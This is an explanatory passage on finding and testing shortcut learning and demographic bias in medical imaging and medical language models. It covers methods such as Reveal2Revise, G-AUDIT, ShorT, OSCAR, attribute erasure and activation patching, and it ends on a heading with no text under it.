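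*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) compared sorting by pixels with sorting by internal channels on a melanoma model. It used only images from the melanoma class, because otherwise the groups might have reflected the diagnosis. Sorting by pixels isolated the images with a black circle around the lesion, where the circle is always in the same place, but scattered the images with rulers across the map. Sorting by internal channels produced one group for the circles and another for the rulers.

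### Reveal2Revise: find, annotate, correct, test again

Reveal2Revise is a cycle that starts with finding an odd group and continues until the model no longer depends on the cue. Pahde and colleagues applied it to four medical datasets. Three already contained suspicious objects, and the researchers added one artificial shortcut to a single class in each of the four.

| Dataset | Task | Cues already in the data | Cue the researchers added |
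|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Melanoma in skin images | Plasters beside harmless lesions, rulers and skin markings beside malignant ones | Black circle, as if from a microscope |
| HyperKvasir | Abnormalities in the digestive tract | Insertion tubes, mostly in normal images | Timestamp |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart on chest X-rays | Pacemakers, more common in patients with an enlarged heart | Extra brightness |
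| PTB-XL | Heart disease in electrocardiograms | None studied | Noise in the first second of one of the 12 leads |

The cycle begins with a search for unusual behaviour. Besides sorting images, the researchers sorted the model's channels by how the model used them and looked for outliers. In the melanoma model, they found channels that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. They had not set out to study hair or tint, so the search can produce leads that nobody was looking for. These leads are not necessarily biases. The tint could come from a camera, or it could be the blue-white veil that dermatologists recognise as a sign of melanoma, and only someone with expertise in skin can tell which.

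Next comes annotation. From a few images that show the cue, the software trains a probe like the one in concept testing and obtains a direction h in the activations. It then gives every other image x a score,

s = h · a(x)

where a(x) stands for the image's activations. A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and trains the probe again. In two of the datasets this brought up images with rulers or pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The direction usually found such images better than any single channel did, but the choice of layer mattered. Early layers of the network were of no use for finding pacemakers, for example. The software can also trace the score back to the pixels and outline the cue, which saves somebody from drawing around hundreds of rulers by hand.

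The correction uses these annotations. One option is to train the model a little further with a penalty whenever its output responds to the outlined area or to the direction h. Another, which takes less computation, is to remove the part of the activations that lies along h each time the model makes a prediction. Both can also harm the model's performance. For example, if the model represents the colours of a suspicious lesion and the natural colour of the skin in overlapping ways, suppressing one weakens the other. A more careful variant therefore intervenes only on images that appear to contain the cue.

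Finally, the developer tests the model again, for instance by pasting the cue into images that lack it and checking whether the predictions still change. Pahde and colleagues report that the cycle made three types of image model more robust.

They also report detecting every cue they had considered, though no single search found them all. The extra brightness was hard to recognise among the channels but easy to find by sorting the images. The timestamp and the electrocardiogram noise were a more basic problem because they did not always stand out as unusual. When a model uses a shortcut for a large share of its patients, that is its normal behaviour and forms one of the main groups. An investigator who examines only the outliers would then miss the most serious bias in the model. The remedy is to look at typical examples from every group, including the large ones.

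These results do not refute Adebayo and colleagues. Pahde's team knew which cues were in the data when they interpreted the groups, and they did not test whether someone without that knowledge would have recognised the cues. Sorting reduces the number of images to inspect from thousands to a few dozen, but somebody still has to notice that all the skin images in a group contain a ruler.

### G-AUDIT: checking the data before opening a model

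Another approach is to look for possible shortcuts in the data instead of examining the model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT for this purpose, as described in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). The study has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

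G-AUDIT takes each attribute that the dataset records about a case, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, and gives it two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The published scores are also adjusted so that 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the portable-machine example, half of the test patients were ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows which machine took the image can guess the diagnosis with 90% accuracy, so H(Y|A) is 0.47 bits. The machine's utility is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 at hospital A, compared with 0 at hospital B.

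An attribute with high utility is harmless if the model cannot detect it from its input. The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image, the text or the measurements. In hospital A, however, a network could predict the machine from the state of the lungs, by recognising who is ill. For tasks in which the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on the ill patients and another on the healthy ones. Everyone within a group has the same diagnosis, so the network cannot use it to predict the machine.

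The researchers applied the method to ISIC 2019, the collection of 25,331 skin images that Pahde and colleagues also used. They reduced the diagnosis to malignant or benign and left out images with missing entries.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
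| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height can be an unexpected source of bias. Different cameras produce images of different sizes, and clinics with different cameras see different patients, so height can stand in for the clinic. It is also the easiest attribute to detect. The researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before the audit, but the network could still detect the original height. Something else about the images, perhaps their sharpness or framing, must have indicated it.

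In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a marker that agrees with the diagnosis in about 63% of images. To estimate how much such a marker could reduce a model's performance, the researchers added an artificial marker that any network can detect, trained models on the marked images and tested them on images in which the marker always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the artificial marker had the same utility as year, height and width, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, since no real hospital would have a camera that left a misleading marker in every image.

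The last row of the table shows that skin colour had no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut. This result does not rule out harm from under-representation, because G-AUDIT does not count errors.

The method also works on text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records that researchers had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that learned the specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. In data on 34,386 intensive care patients, some of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as temperature. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on the ward's habits as well as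 the patient's condition.

G-AUDIT can rank these risks, but someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which attributes, such as age, a model may legitimately use. The audit does not show whether a particular model uses an attribute, but developers can use the ranking to decide what to test.

### Four scanners of the same model

Such an attribute can easily escape notice, as a study of photoacoustic imaging illustrates. This technique sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue emits as it absorbs the light, in order to map blood and oxygen. Datasets are small, so researchers are tempted to pool images from several hospitals, which seems safe if the hospitals all use the same scanner model. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four scanners of the same make and model.

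Each scanner had its own flaws. One had four broken sensors out of 256 and produced ring-shaped noise. On another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The scanners also differed in laser energy and in the membrane of the probe. The team then used calf images from two of the scanners, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs). They applied five corrections to remove the differences between the scanners, which largely eliminated the most obvious artefacts.

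A network still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. On patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, the AUC was 0.98 with all the wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one. The signal that identified the scanner was therefore present throughout the imaged tissue, so cropping would not have removed it.

In G-AUDIT's terms, which Bender and colleagues adopt, the scanner was highly detectable. To study utility, they varied how strongly disease was linked to the scanner by selecting which patients to train on. In a balanced dataset, a correlation of 0.5 means that one scanner imaged 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy. At that level, the disease model tended to call patients ill on one scanner and healthy on the other. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the scanners, and the share of ill people by 31, although the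 second figure is imprecise. In a model trained without the link, the gaps were 7 and 13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Some bias appeared even at a correlation of 0.25.

One reason is that the shortcut was much easier than the task, since the scanner could be recognised perfectly while the AUC for the disease was only about 0.77. The researchers deliberately created the link between scanner and disease, so the study does not show that existing photoacoustic models are biased. The two scanners were also slightly different versions of the same model, which may explain part of the effect.

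Heat maps did reveal the shortcut here. Bender and colleagues made the maps with a method related to Grad-CAM and averaged them over all test patients. Without the link, the average map was brightest in the middle of the tissue. As the link grew stronger, the bright areas moved to the region above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose, and finally formed the arc of the ring-shaped noise. A single map might have looked like an oddity, but the average over many patients was hard to dismiss. The team also had a model without the shortcut for comparison and already knew what the noise looked like.

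### When the cue is not in the records

Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have automatically found known shortcuts, such as chest drains, that researchers had to find by inspecting images. It could do so only if somebody had recorded which patients had a drain. ICT&health gives the example of two skin clinics, one of which treats more high-risk patients and regularly places a ruler beside the lesion. The ISIC audit has no attribute for rulers, so it might show through image height that the clinics differ, but not that the ruler is one of the differences.

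Sorting heat maps or channels does not require the dataset to have a column for rulers, because it starts from what the model does. It can reveal that a model relies on rulers, but only after the model has learned to do so, and only if the investigator can inspect the model's internals and recognise what the images in a group have in common. The two approaches could also be combined by using the probe from Reveal2Revise to label the images that contain rulers, which would give the dataset the missing column for G-AUDIT to score.

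Both would miss some cues. If the photoacoustic dataset had recorded the scanner's model but not which unit took each image, every patient would have had the same entry, and its utility would have been 0. Even recording the unit would not be enough if its sensors wore out or its software changed. A team that examined its healthy volunteers first and its patients a year later could then train a model that recognises the age of the scanner. The date of each image would be the only recorded trace of the problem, and somebody would have to think to include it in the audit.

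## If a model can tell a patient's race, sex or age, does it use it?

Almost every medical dataset records age and sex, and many record race, so an investigator can treat them as possible shortcuts from the start. It is harder to show whether a diagnostic model depends on them. They leave traces throughout an image, so an investigator can't crop them out like a side marker. Using them is also not always wrong, since age, for example, affects the risk of hip fracture.

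### Recognising race on an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that ordinary neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally assume they cannot do themselves. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and it remained high at hospitals that had supplied no training images.

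The researchers found no simple explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still recognised race in patients whose X-rays showed no disease, and after the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital also did well, so differences in equipment are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

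Degrading the images did not isolate the cue either. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring them lowered it to 0.64–0.72. The networks still recognised race after another filter removed the large shapes and kept only fine texture, leaving no visible anatomy. When the researchers covered the areas Grad-CAM highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or more.

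In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for recognising White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. A network given only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row, but 0.60 with the middle square of the bottom row.

Race is easier to predict from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well to other hospitals. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. Such differences may also explain part of the X-ray result, since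 Lang and colleagues linked one network's predictions of race to bedside imaging.

Gichoya and colleagues see an enormous risk in these results because a radiologist looking at the same image could not tell that a model was treating Black patients differently. Comparing the model's errors across groups could reveal the difference, but not whether the model's use of race caused it.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

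Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a chest X-ray model trained only to detect disease contains information about race. They trained a probe on the activations that feed the model's last layer. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, White patients with 0.84 and Asian patients with 0.80. The researchers concluded that such models are likely to incorporate cues related to race in their decisions, but the probe alone cannot establish that.

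A small example shows why. Suppose the last layer of a model receives two numbers for each patient: h₁, which measures the cloudiness of the lungs, and h₂, which rises with the patient's age. The model computes

disease score = 3h₁ + 0h₂

A probe can predict age perfectly by giving h₂ a large weight, but the model's own weight for h₂ is zero, so h₂ has no effect on the disease score. Because a probe has its own weights, it shows what information a later layer could use, not whether the model's last layer uses it. In a real network, thousands of activations each mix several kinds of information, so nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the model uses age.

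In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two models to detect pleural effusion. One learned from balanced data, and the other from biased data in which almost all the patients with an effusion were women and almost all those without one were men. The probe recognised sex with an AUC of 0.924 in the biased model and 0.909 in the balanced one, so the probe results alone would have made the two models look nearly alike. But the biased model was much less accurate for the group it handled worst.

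### Changing how much the model knows

If a model uses age, changing how much information about age its activations contain should change its behaviour. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called ShorT based on this idea.

The researchers gave a chest X-ray model a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. Training adjusts those features based on the errors in both outputs. The researchers multiplied the adjustments from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor increases the information about age in the features, a negative one reduces it, and zero gives the ordinary disease model. They trained five models for each of 25 factors, 125 in total.

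A probe then measured how much information about age each model contained. Its average error could range from about 6.4 years, achieved by a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, the result of guessing the average age for everybody. To measure unfairness, the researchers fitted two logistic regressions. One described how the chance of detecting the disease in ill patients changed with age, and the other did the same for false alarms in healthy patients. The unfairness score is the average size of the two age coefficients:

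s = (|β_ill| + |β_healthy|) / 2

A score of 0.01 means the odds change by a factor of e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105, or about 10.5%, per decade of age.

If a model uses age as a shortcut, s should rise as the probe's error falls. Brown and colleagues checked this by removing some patients from the data to strengthen or weaken the link between age and pleural effusion.

| Data | Average age gap between ill and healthy patients | Correlation between probe error and unfairness |
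|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to 0 | 0.116, not distinguishable from 0 |

The amount of age information alone was a poor predictor of fairness. Among models whose probe error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade with balanced data and 47% with biased data. The biased data also produced a higher AUC (0.901 versus 0.883), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the less fair models.

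ShorT also found a shortcut based on race in models that detect an enlarged heart. Some versions with less information about race were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate.

The result was different for a skin model. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model contained a lot of information about age and missed acne more often in older patients. Yet changing the amount of age information had no statistically significant effect on unfairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that the labels or images may be worse for them. If so, removing age from the model would not help, but adding more pictures of older patients might. The finding is not conclusive, because the correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 (p = 0.02) that counted as a shortcut in the original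 X-ray data.

The test requires the training data, the recorded attribute and enough computing power to train dozens of models. It shows whether a training method produces a shortcut, but not how strongly a particular trained model relies on it.

### Comparing the heat maps of three models

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a method that examines a finished model by comparing it with two others, which the investigator has to train. One predicts the attribute, such as sex. The other predicts the disease but is trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated.

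The software computes a heat map from each model for every test image, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by their average attribution. It then takes the median rank of each region over all images. This gives three lists of ranks: T for the audited model, A for the attribute model and B for the balanced model.

T and A may agree for an innocent reason. Fluid collects at the bottom of the lungs, where the shadow of the breast also lies, so both models might give that area a high rank. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to predict T from B and A from B, and compares only what is left over:

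e_T = T − (predicted from B)

e_A = A − (predicted from B)

shortcut score = correlation of e_T with e_A

A high score means that the audited model differs from the balanced one in the same regions that help to recognise the attribute. In the strongly biased chest X-ray data, each of the two rare combinations of sex and diagnosis had 25 images out of 10,000. The score was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. As the researchers raised the number of images to 2,000 per rare combination, the score fell towards zero, while the probe's AUC for sex in the first network hardly changed. The score was 0.89 for a model that detected Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, where the diagnosis had a similar link to sex.

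OSCAR has the same weaknesses as the heat maps it relies on, and its standard version uses Grad-CAM, which missed a planted marker in an earlier example. The images must also line up, so that each region shows roughly the same body part in every patient. The balanced model is only an approximate reference, because it may use the attribute too.

An average over all patients can also hide a shortcut that the model uses only for some of them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compare the three models separately for each image. They produce one map of the regions that contribute to the shortcut score and another of the regions where the audited and balanced models agree beyond what the attribute model explains. The software then describes each image's pair of maps, v, as a mixture of eight recurring patterns:

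v ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈

The patterns p are the same for all images, while the weights w vary from image to image. For each pattern, a person inspects the images with the largest weights and checks their error rates. On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the disease-related patterns were in the lungs. Images chosen because they resembled high-error groups contained more of the model's errors than a random sample of the same size.

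To test whether these regions affected the diagnosis, the researchers weakened the model's features in the shortcut regions and strengthened them in the disease regions. In a transformer for chest X-rays, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points. In a convolutional network, it changed the gap by only 0.1 points. Suppressing the shortcut regions alone was also unreliable for skin images and microscope slides. In those tests, the attribute was the source of the image, which may affect the whole picture through differences in staining or resolution, for example.

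### Erasing age and sex

In erasure, an investigator removes the part of a model's activations that carries an attribute and measures what the model loses. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) applies erasure to foundation models, which are large pre-trained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, x, for use in many tasks. A simple classifier then learns to predict the disease from x.

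The first step is to find the directions in which the average patient differs by age and by sex:

d_age = mean of x for patients aged 60 or over − mean of x for younger patients

d_sex = mean of x for one sex − mean of x for the other

After making the two directions perpendicular and scaling each to length 1, which gives u₁ and u₂, the software subtracts whatever part of x lies along them:

x̃ = x − (x·u₁)u₁ − (x·u₂)u₂

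If x were (3, 4) and the only direction to erase were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The investigator then trains a new disease classifier on the erased numbers and compares its AUC on held-out patients with that of the original classifier:

Δ = AUC after erasure − AUC before erasure

A loss (negative Δ) has two possible explanations. The classifier may have used age because older people in the dataset were more often ill, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or the disease may change the image in the same way as ageing, which he calls an overlap. For example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age would also erase signs of glaucoma.

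Removing any two directions can reduce accuracy, so Sharma repeats the erasure after randomly shuffling the patients' ages and sexes. The original erasure is evidence that the model uses age or sex only if it reduces accuracy more than the shuffled version does.

### Repeating the test on matched patients

A shortcut works only while age and sex predict the diagnosis. Sharma therefore pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years. Within these pairs, age and sex reveal almost nothing about who is ill. He trains the classifier again on the pairs, repeats the erasure and subtracts the average result for shuffled attributes:

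E = Δ on matched patients − average Δ on matched patients with shuffled attributes

E should be close to zero if the original loss came from a shortcut, but should remain negative if it came from an overlap, because the disease still resembles ageing when everybody is the same age. Sharma uses 20 shuffles and repeats the whole procedure with 20 different sets of pairs, since one set could give a misleading result by chance.

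A drop in AUC after erasure is evidence of overlap only if it is larger than the drop with shuffled attributes. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasure reduced the AUC on matched patients by 0.023, which would suggest a clear overlap on its own, but shuffled attributes reduced it by 0.024.

The study covers six models in 12 settings. Three models analysed eye photographs from two glaucoma datasets, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and three analysed NIH chest X-rays for two findings. Each cell in the table gives the range over three models.

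| Task | Pairs matched on age | Δ, all patients | E, matched on age | E, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | −0.090 to −0.032 | +0.003 to +0.017 | Not tested, too few pairs |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | −0.022 to −0.008 | −0.008 to +0.001 | −0.0009 to +0.0005 |
| Enlarged heart | 1,496 | −0.026 to −0.016 | −0.008 to −0.002 | −0.0002 to +0.0005 |
| Pleural effusion | 3,033 | −0.022 to −0.013 | −0.0004 to +0.0003 | −0.0004 to +0.0004 |

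Erasure reduced the AUC in all 12 settings, by up to 0.09 on PAPILA. The healthy people in that dataset are younger than the patients, so age is a useful cue. After matching, erasure no longer caused a detectable loss. The classifiers still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had also learned real signs of glaucoma.

In four other settings, a small loss remained after matching on age and disappeared after matching on sex as well. An investigator who had matched only on age would have attributed the remaining loss to biology, when it came from a shortcut based on sex. The same mistake could happen with any unmatched attribute, and Sharma did not match on hospital or device.

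The amount of age information in a model again did not predict how much the model relied on it. On PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 contained much less age information than RETFound, a model built for eye photographs, but erasing that information reduced DINOv2's performance more (by 0.090, against 0.057 for RETFound).

### Checking the test with planted answers

A result of "no overlap" means something only if the test can detect one. Sharma therefore constructed cases with known answers.

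One check used younger healthy people for comparison, which widened the age gap between ill and healthy patients in ODIR-5K from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The loss on all patients nearly doubled for RETFound, from 0.030 to 0.058, while E after matching on age stayed about the same (−0.006 and −0.005), as it should, because the disease itself had not changed.

In another, he planted an overlap by shifting the numbers for every ill patient along the age direction. On chest X-rays, E was −0.010 after a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and −0.024 after a shift of half a standard deviation. The test was less sensitive on eye photographs, where the larger shift produced an E of only −0.007 even though the loss on all patients was 0.125. The new classifier had recovered much of the erased information from other directions correlated with age. The test did not detect another kind of planted overlap,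 in which the label depended on each patient's exact position along the age direction.

The test also produced false alarms when Sharma planted a pure age shortcut, wrongly indicating an overlap in three of six attempts with DINOv2 and in none with RETFound. The false values reached about 0.005 AUC, so he treats that as the smallest effect the test can resolve. All the real results after matching on both age and sex are well below that. They rule out a large overlap of the kind the test detects, but a small one, or one spread over many directions, could still exist.

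Erasure can also be incomplete. After erasure, simple linear probes could not recognise patients aged 60 or over, which is the usual sign of success. But a small neural network still recognised them in ODIR-5K, with an AUC of 0.715 for RETFound, compared with 0.722 before. When Achara and colleagues (2025) removed the sex direction from their deliberately biased models, classification performance did not change. Unchanged performance after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the attribute.

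A hospital may also adapt a model after an audit. When Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA, the model's AUC hardly changed, but its glaucoma scores for healthy eyes followed age almost twice as closely as before.

### When is it right to use age or sex?

Doctors use age and sex all the time. Breast cancer is far more common in women, and glaucoma becomes more common with age. Brown and colleagues point out that ignoring such facts may make a model perform worse.

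Suppose that 1% of the 40-year-olds and 8% of the 75-year-olds at a clinic have glaucoma. One patient of each age has a photograph showing the same sign, which is ten times as common in eyes with glaucoma as in healthy eyes. The probability of glaucoma is then 9% for the younger patient and 47% for the older one. A model that reports these figures is using age correctly. But if the clinic refers everyone above 20%, only the older patient is referred. Healthy older people will receive more false alarms, and the clinic will miss more glaucoma in younger people.

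A model that uses age correctly can therefore produce unequal error rates. Whether this is unfair depends partly on how a doctor uses the score. A doctor who already considers the patient's age might prefer a score based only on the signs in the eye, since otherwise age counts twice.

The case against using these attributes is strongest for patients whose disease is uncommon in their group, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma. A model that gives too much weight to the group and too little to the image will make the most mistakes on these patients. Brown and colleagues compare this to stereotyping. They also argue that when an attribute is a social category, or has no known link to the disease, any use of it is likely to be a shortcut.

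The two studies define a shortcut differently. Brown and colleagues use the word only for an effect that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Sharma uses it for any reliance on a link in the data between age or sex and the diagnosis. By Sharma's definition, the model at the imaginary clinic also uses a shortcut, because its reliance on age would disappear among patients of the same age. The matched test can show whether a disease resembles ageing, but not whether a statistical link with age holds for the patients a clinic will see. The link in PAPILA probably doesn't, because the choice of healthy volunteers exaggerated it.

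Overlap between the signs of age and the signs of disease can still make a model unfair. If a model estimates a higher age for eyes with glaucoma, it may also rate healthy old eyes as more likely to have glaucoma.

### What happened to fairness at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that developers have tried to make fair remain fair at other hospitals. They used six methods to train 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on images from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

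Ordinary models had large gaps in error rates, up to 30% between age groups. Within a single task, models that contained more information about an attribute also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the examples reported. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern among models trained on the same biased data, but it did not hold when they compared models trained on different data. The correlations therefore need not contradict the finding that such information does not predict fairness.

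At the original hospital, removing the attribute worked well. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20% gap in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some methods closed this gap with a similar AUC. One of them trains a second network to recognise the patient's group and penalises the model when that network succeeds. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that such methods could succeed, because information about race is so widespread in the images. Müller and Berens compared several ways of separating information about sex from signs of disease, and the best models combined this separation with rebalanced training data.

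As the clinic example would suggest, among models that identify X-rays without any finding, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in how accurate their predicted probabilities were. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

Models that had a high AUC in Boston generally had one elsewhere too, but their fairness often did not carry over. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and an attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new hospitals, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at the new hospitals was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

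Models that contained less information about the patients' age, sex and race were often the fairest at the new hospitals. A probe may therefore help a developer choose a model for use at other hospitals, although it cannot prove that a particular model uses an attribute.

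## What can be seen inside a medical language model?

A hospital note may state a patient's gender or race in a single word, or it may only be implied by other details, such as the need for an interpreter. Language models turn such notes into summaries, risk estimates and advice. Anyone can read and change the activations of openly published models, so researchers can erase an attribute such as race from them, or replace it with a different one and record how the model's answer changes.

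### Copying "male" into another prompt

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They worked mainly with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose language model, and had it write 1,000 short patient cases for each disease. Women made up 98% of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 64% in US studies. They made up 94% of its patients with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% in US studies. GPT-4 exaggerates the same sex differences.

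To find where the model represents gender, the researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for the word "Male" in one layer.
2. They ran it on a prompt asking for a case of, say, multiple sclerosis, and replaced the activations of one token in the same layer with the saved ones.
3. They let the model finish and checked how likely it now was to write "Male".

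They repeated this for every layer and every token of the prompt. In each layer they replaced only the output of the MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and left the attention part alone. The rewrite score measures the effect:

R = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* is the probability after it. If the patch raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, R is 0.5, because the patch has closed half the gap between 0.06 and 1.

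The score was highest in layer 18, in the middle of the network, at the last token of the disease's name. The model therefore links the disease to a gender before it writes anything about the patient. A variant of the experiment supports this: when the researchers copied activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer, instead of from "Male", the patients the model described also became men.

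In OLMo-7B, the patch changed the patient's gender in every case only when the researchers multiplied the copied activations by two or more. The text remained fluent, and in the example they print, the disease and most of the medical history stayed the same. But activations of twice the usual size may never occur in normal use, so the result shows that this one place can control the patient's gender, but not how much it normally does.

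Race was harder to change. OLMo-7B generated mostly Black patients for sarcoidosis and mostly Asian patients for hepatitis B. Patches to an early layer (4) and to the middle layers (18 to 20) affected race, but patching any single layer had less effect than it had on gender. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better. The table shows how often three other models produced the intended patient, with the race figures averaged over three target races.

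| Model and disease | Intended change | One layer | One layer, scaled up | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple sclerosis | To male | 23% | 100% | Not given |
| Gemma-2-9B, multiple sclerosis | To male | 83% | 85% | Not given |
| OLMo-2-32B, multiple sclerosis | To male | 96% | 96% | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hepatitis B | To another race | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, sarcoidosis | To another race | 23% | 24% | 91% |
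| OLMo-2-32B, sarcoidosis | To another race | 6% | 8% | 76% |

After the tests on invented patients, the team patched the models while they answered questions about real hospital notes, and the patches changed predictions of whether a patient was at risk of depression. In one pair of outputs, the answer for the male patient gave no direct indication of risk, while the answer for the female patient listed anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and the loss of her apartment. In another pair, the White patient was rated not at risk and the Black patient at risk, partly because of an interest in alternative medicine. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, so a doctor who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that gender or race had decided it. These pairs are examples and do not show how often a patch reverses a prediction.

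### Splitting activations into features

Patching tests an attribute the investigator has chosen. To find what else a model associates with that attribute, the investigator has to read the model's activations, each of which usually mixes several kinds of information. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability*, an introduction for radiologists, explains that this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have units.

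A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the mixture. It converts the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

ĥ = b + Dz

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to the activations. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. In this common version, the second term penalises using many features.

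Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, at a penalty of 7λ. Setting the third feature to 5 gives the same result at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third feature alone. Real autoencoders have thousands of features. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, about 77 of some 16,000 features were active for each token.

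Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and test its influence by changing its strength. Khosravi describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. A model received the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, which would point to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a feature for pre-eclampsia, the model instead chose decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

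### One feature for Black patients and cocaine

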